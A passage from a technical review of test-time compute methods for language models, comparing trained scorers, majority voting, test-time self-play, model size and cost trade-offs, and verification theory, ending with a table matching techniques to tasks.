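| Samples drawn on average | Countdown, scorer | Countdown, vote | GSM8K, scorer | GSM8K, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 60.6% | 74.7% | 69.4% |
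| 4 | 96.2% | 66.7% | 75.2% | 74.6% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 74.0% | 76.2% | 75.6% |
| 32 | 96.9% | 75.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |

Two scored samples take the same compute as four majority-vote samples. At that budget, scoring still does better on Countdown, but the two methods are nearly tied on GSM8K, at 74.7% and 74.6%. With four scored samples against eight votes, they remain within half a percentage point of each other.

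The Countdown result demonstrates ranking well but is a poor guide to practice, because a short program can check exactly whether a proposed expression hits the target, which makes a scorer unnecessary. GSM8K is closer to the usual situation, and ranking's advantage there was small. Training the scorer also takes compute, which is worthwhile only if the user has many similar problems.

### Hard programs and weak tests

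In November 2026, Yoshiyama and colleagues compared several methods across their scale of checks, from one that accepts every program to the full set of tests. They used 28 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time.

Their own method, test-time self-play, retrains the model for each problem:

1. One copy of the model invents exercises related to the problem, with tests.
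2. A second copy tries to solve them.
3. Both copies learn from the results, and the cycle repeats for 50 rounds.
4. The second copy writes eight programs for the original problem.

The researchers compared self-play with eight plain samples, functional majority voting, and ACE, which repeatedly improves written advice for the model. Each method's score was the share of correct programs among those that passed the check. Self-play had the highest average score at every strength of the check, and its lead grew as the check weakened. With no check, it raised the score by 35 percentage points.

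The comparison doesn't hold compute equal. Each round of self-play includes 384 attempts at exercises, so 50 rounds take 19,200 attempts, plus the compute needed to invent exercises and update the model. Most of the improvement came in the first ten rounds, but even those take 3,840 attempts.

With the full tests, ordinary resampling would need far less compute. The researchers selected 28 problems that each had at least one correct program among 512 samples. Based on the paper's success rates for each problem, a single sample is correct 27% of the time on average, and eight samples include a correct program 66% of the time. Self-play is therefore worth considering when the check is weak and the problem is valuable enough to justify thousands of attempts.

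The same list shows that voting struggled because the correct behaviour was the most common one among the samples on only 10 of the 28 problems. Voting did slightly better than self-play on those 10. Its accuracy dropped sharply where the correct behaviour was the second most common, and it failed where the correct behaviour ranked lower.

Self-play barely helped on the nine problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, and plain sampling with a strong check did slightly better on them.

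### Several cheap attempts or one expensive one

The same compute can also be used to run a larger model. Brown and colleagues found that, with the same number of floating-point operations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct always had higher coverage than Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean problems. On programming contests, the larger model almost always had higher coverage.

They also compared prices on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, with the same agent software for each model. The prices are from 2024.

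| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

DeepSeek's figure is coverage, whereas the other two models had one attempt at each issue. A developer without the hidden tests would have to pick one of DeepSeek's five patches. To match Claude's result, the developer would need to pick correctly on 90% of the issues for which DeepSeek wrote at least one correct patch.

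Five DeepSeek attempts cost 3.6 cents per issue and one Claude attempt cost 17 cents, which leaves 13.4 cents for choosing among the five patches. The developer could spend nearly four times as much on checking each patch as on generating it before the DeepSeek option cost as much as Claude. The developer would still have to measure whether a check at that price is right often enough.

Large batches can lower the price of repeated sampling further. The hardware needs to process the samples' shared prompt only once, and a batch job can use the hardware more fully than a chatbot that has to reply quickly.

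### Predicting the gain before paying for it

Zhang and Li tried to predict how much best-of-N would help a model before running the reward model. They tested 56 combinations of model, training method and type of task (mathematics or programming). For each one, they generated 64 answers to each of 200 problems with known answers, at three temperatures, and computed four statistics:

- how much the share of the most common answer varies from problem to problem
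- how widely the answers to a typical problem are spread, measured by entropy
- how much the length of the answers varies
- how early the first correct sample appears

A simple linear formula using these statistics ranked combinations it had not seen by their gain from best-of-N, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. The five combinations that an earlier, longer formula ranked highest gained 18 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for five chosen at random.

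A single statistic may be enough for most of that success. On a common set of 50 combinations, the average spread of answers alone predicted the ranking about as well as all four statistics (0.889 versus 0.890), and it doesn't require known answers. Single-sample accuracy was a poor guide, with a correlation of −0.24.

The earlier formula could not predict gains from majority voting (a correlation of 0.00), and it ranked programming tasks worse than chance when fitted only to mathematics (−0.56). Fitting the formula also requires fully scoring about 19 combinations, so it saves compute only for someone who would otherwise score dozens of them. Someone choosing between two or three models can instead test each selection method on a few hundred labelled problems.

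### Does verification use extra compute better?

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues argue in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) that methods with verification benefit more from a larger budget than methods without it. Their theory compares two ways of training a model. A verifier-free method trains the model to imitate *n* correct expert solutions. A verifier-based method labels *n* of the model's own solutions as right or wrong, and uses the labels as rewards in training or to train a scorer.

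This use of "verifier-based" is broader than in most work on selection, because it includes models trained on right-or-wrong rewards even if nobody checks their answers afterwards.

In the theory, the model has a budget of H tokens per problem and earns a point for every token left when it reaches the correct answer. Ignoring constants, a model trained by imitation on n examples can fall short of the best comparable expert by H/√n, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, these shortfalls become √H and a constant, so quadrupling the budget roughly doubles the gap between the two methods.

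The result rests on two assumptions about the original model:

- **Heterogeneity:** Its correct solutions to the same problem differ greatly in length. An imitator then has to copy a mixture of quick and slow solutions.
- **Anti-concentration:** A fixed share of its solutions score clearly above its own average. The labels then have something better to pick out.

Setlur and colleagues found both properties in Llama models on MATH. About a quarter of the correct solutions were far enough above average to meet the second property. Best-of-N with a trained scorer matched the accuracy of an imitating model with an eighth of the tokens, although this count excludes the scorer's compute. The first property affected which method was more accurate. The imitating model beat best-of-N by 2.1 points on problems where solutions varied little, but trailed it by 4.7 points where they varied most.

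The theorem doesn't prove that the difference in accuracy must widen, though it did widen in the MATH tests. The maximum score is about H, so a gap of √H is 10% of the maximum when H is 100 and 1% when H is 10,000. The bound for imitation describes the worst case, in which the expert is as hard to copy as the assumptions allow.

The argument also doesn't show whether voting or using a judge is better, because the comparison leaves out majority voting. Verifier-free and verifier-based training can mix, as in the R1-Distill models. They learned by imitation, which is verifier-free, but the solutions they imitated came from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with right-or-wrong rewards.

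### Matching the technique to the task

The evidence is strongest for short-answer mathematics, where several studies have measured compute or compared methods on the same samples. For free-form text, the advice below relies on experiments that used another reward model in place of human judgement. The rows are starting points, and results from a trial on labelled examples from the actual task should take precedence over them.

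| Answers and available check | Budget or cost of errors | Technique to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer with an exact check | Any budget | Resample until an answer passes | 512 samples and the full tests are enough for all 28 problems of Yoshiyama and colleagues |
| Short answers, no check | Up to about 100 samples | Majority vote | A reasoning judge needed 4 to 64 times the compute to match it in tests by Singhi and colleagues |
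| Short answers, cheap scorer | Slightly more than a vote | Weighted vote | Up to 5.1% better than voting for 2% more compute in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* |
| Short answers, correct ones often in the minority | Enough labelled data to train a scorer | Best-of-N with that scorer | 38.3% against 19.3% for voting on such GSM8K problems in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* |
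| Short answers to hard problems, no trained scorer | At least 16 times the cost of a full vote | Judge that reasons | Gains over voting in every setting tested by Singhi and colleagues |
| Scored answers, flexible waiting time | Few samples on average | Resampling with a threshold | At least as accurate as best-of-N if the ROC curve is concave, as Dorner and colleagues proved |
| Programs, test inputs without expected outputs | Tens of samples | Functional majority vote | A rise from 30.8% to 41.2% in tests by Launer and colleagues |
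| Programs, incomplete tests | Accepted errors are costly | Strong generator with very few attempts | Five attempts or fewer at a 4-point penalty for the Llama models of Stroebl and colleagues |
| Programs, weak tests or none | Thousands of attempts for one valuable problem | Test-time self-play | A gain of 35 points without a check, measured by Yoshiyama and colleagues |
| Search answers that must meet several conditions | 4 to 16 samples | Check each condition separately | A rise from 49.5% to 70.0% with FineVerify |
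| Free-form text, no check | Moderate number of samples | Best-of-N, with N tuned on labelled examples | True quality rose and then fell as N grew in experiments by Gao and colleagues |
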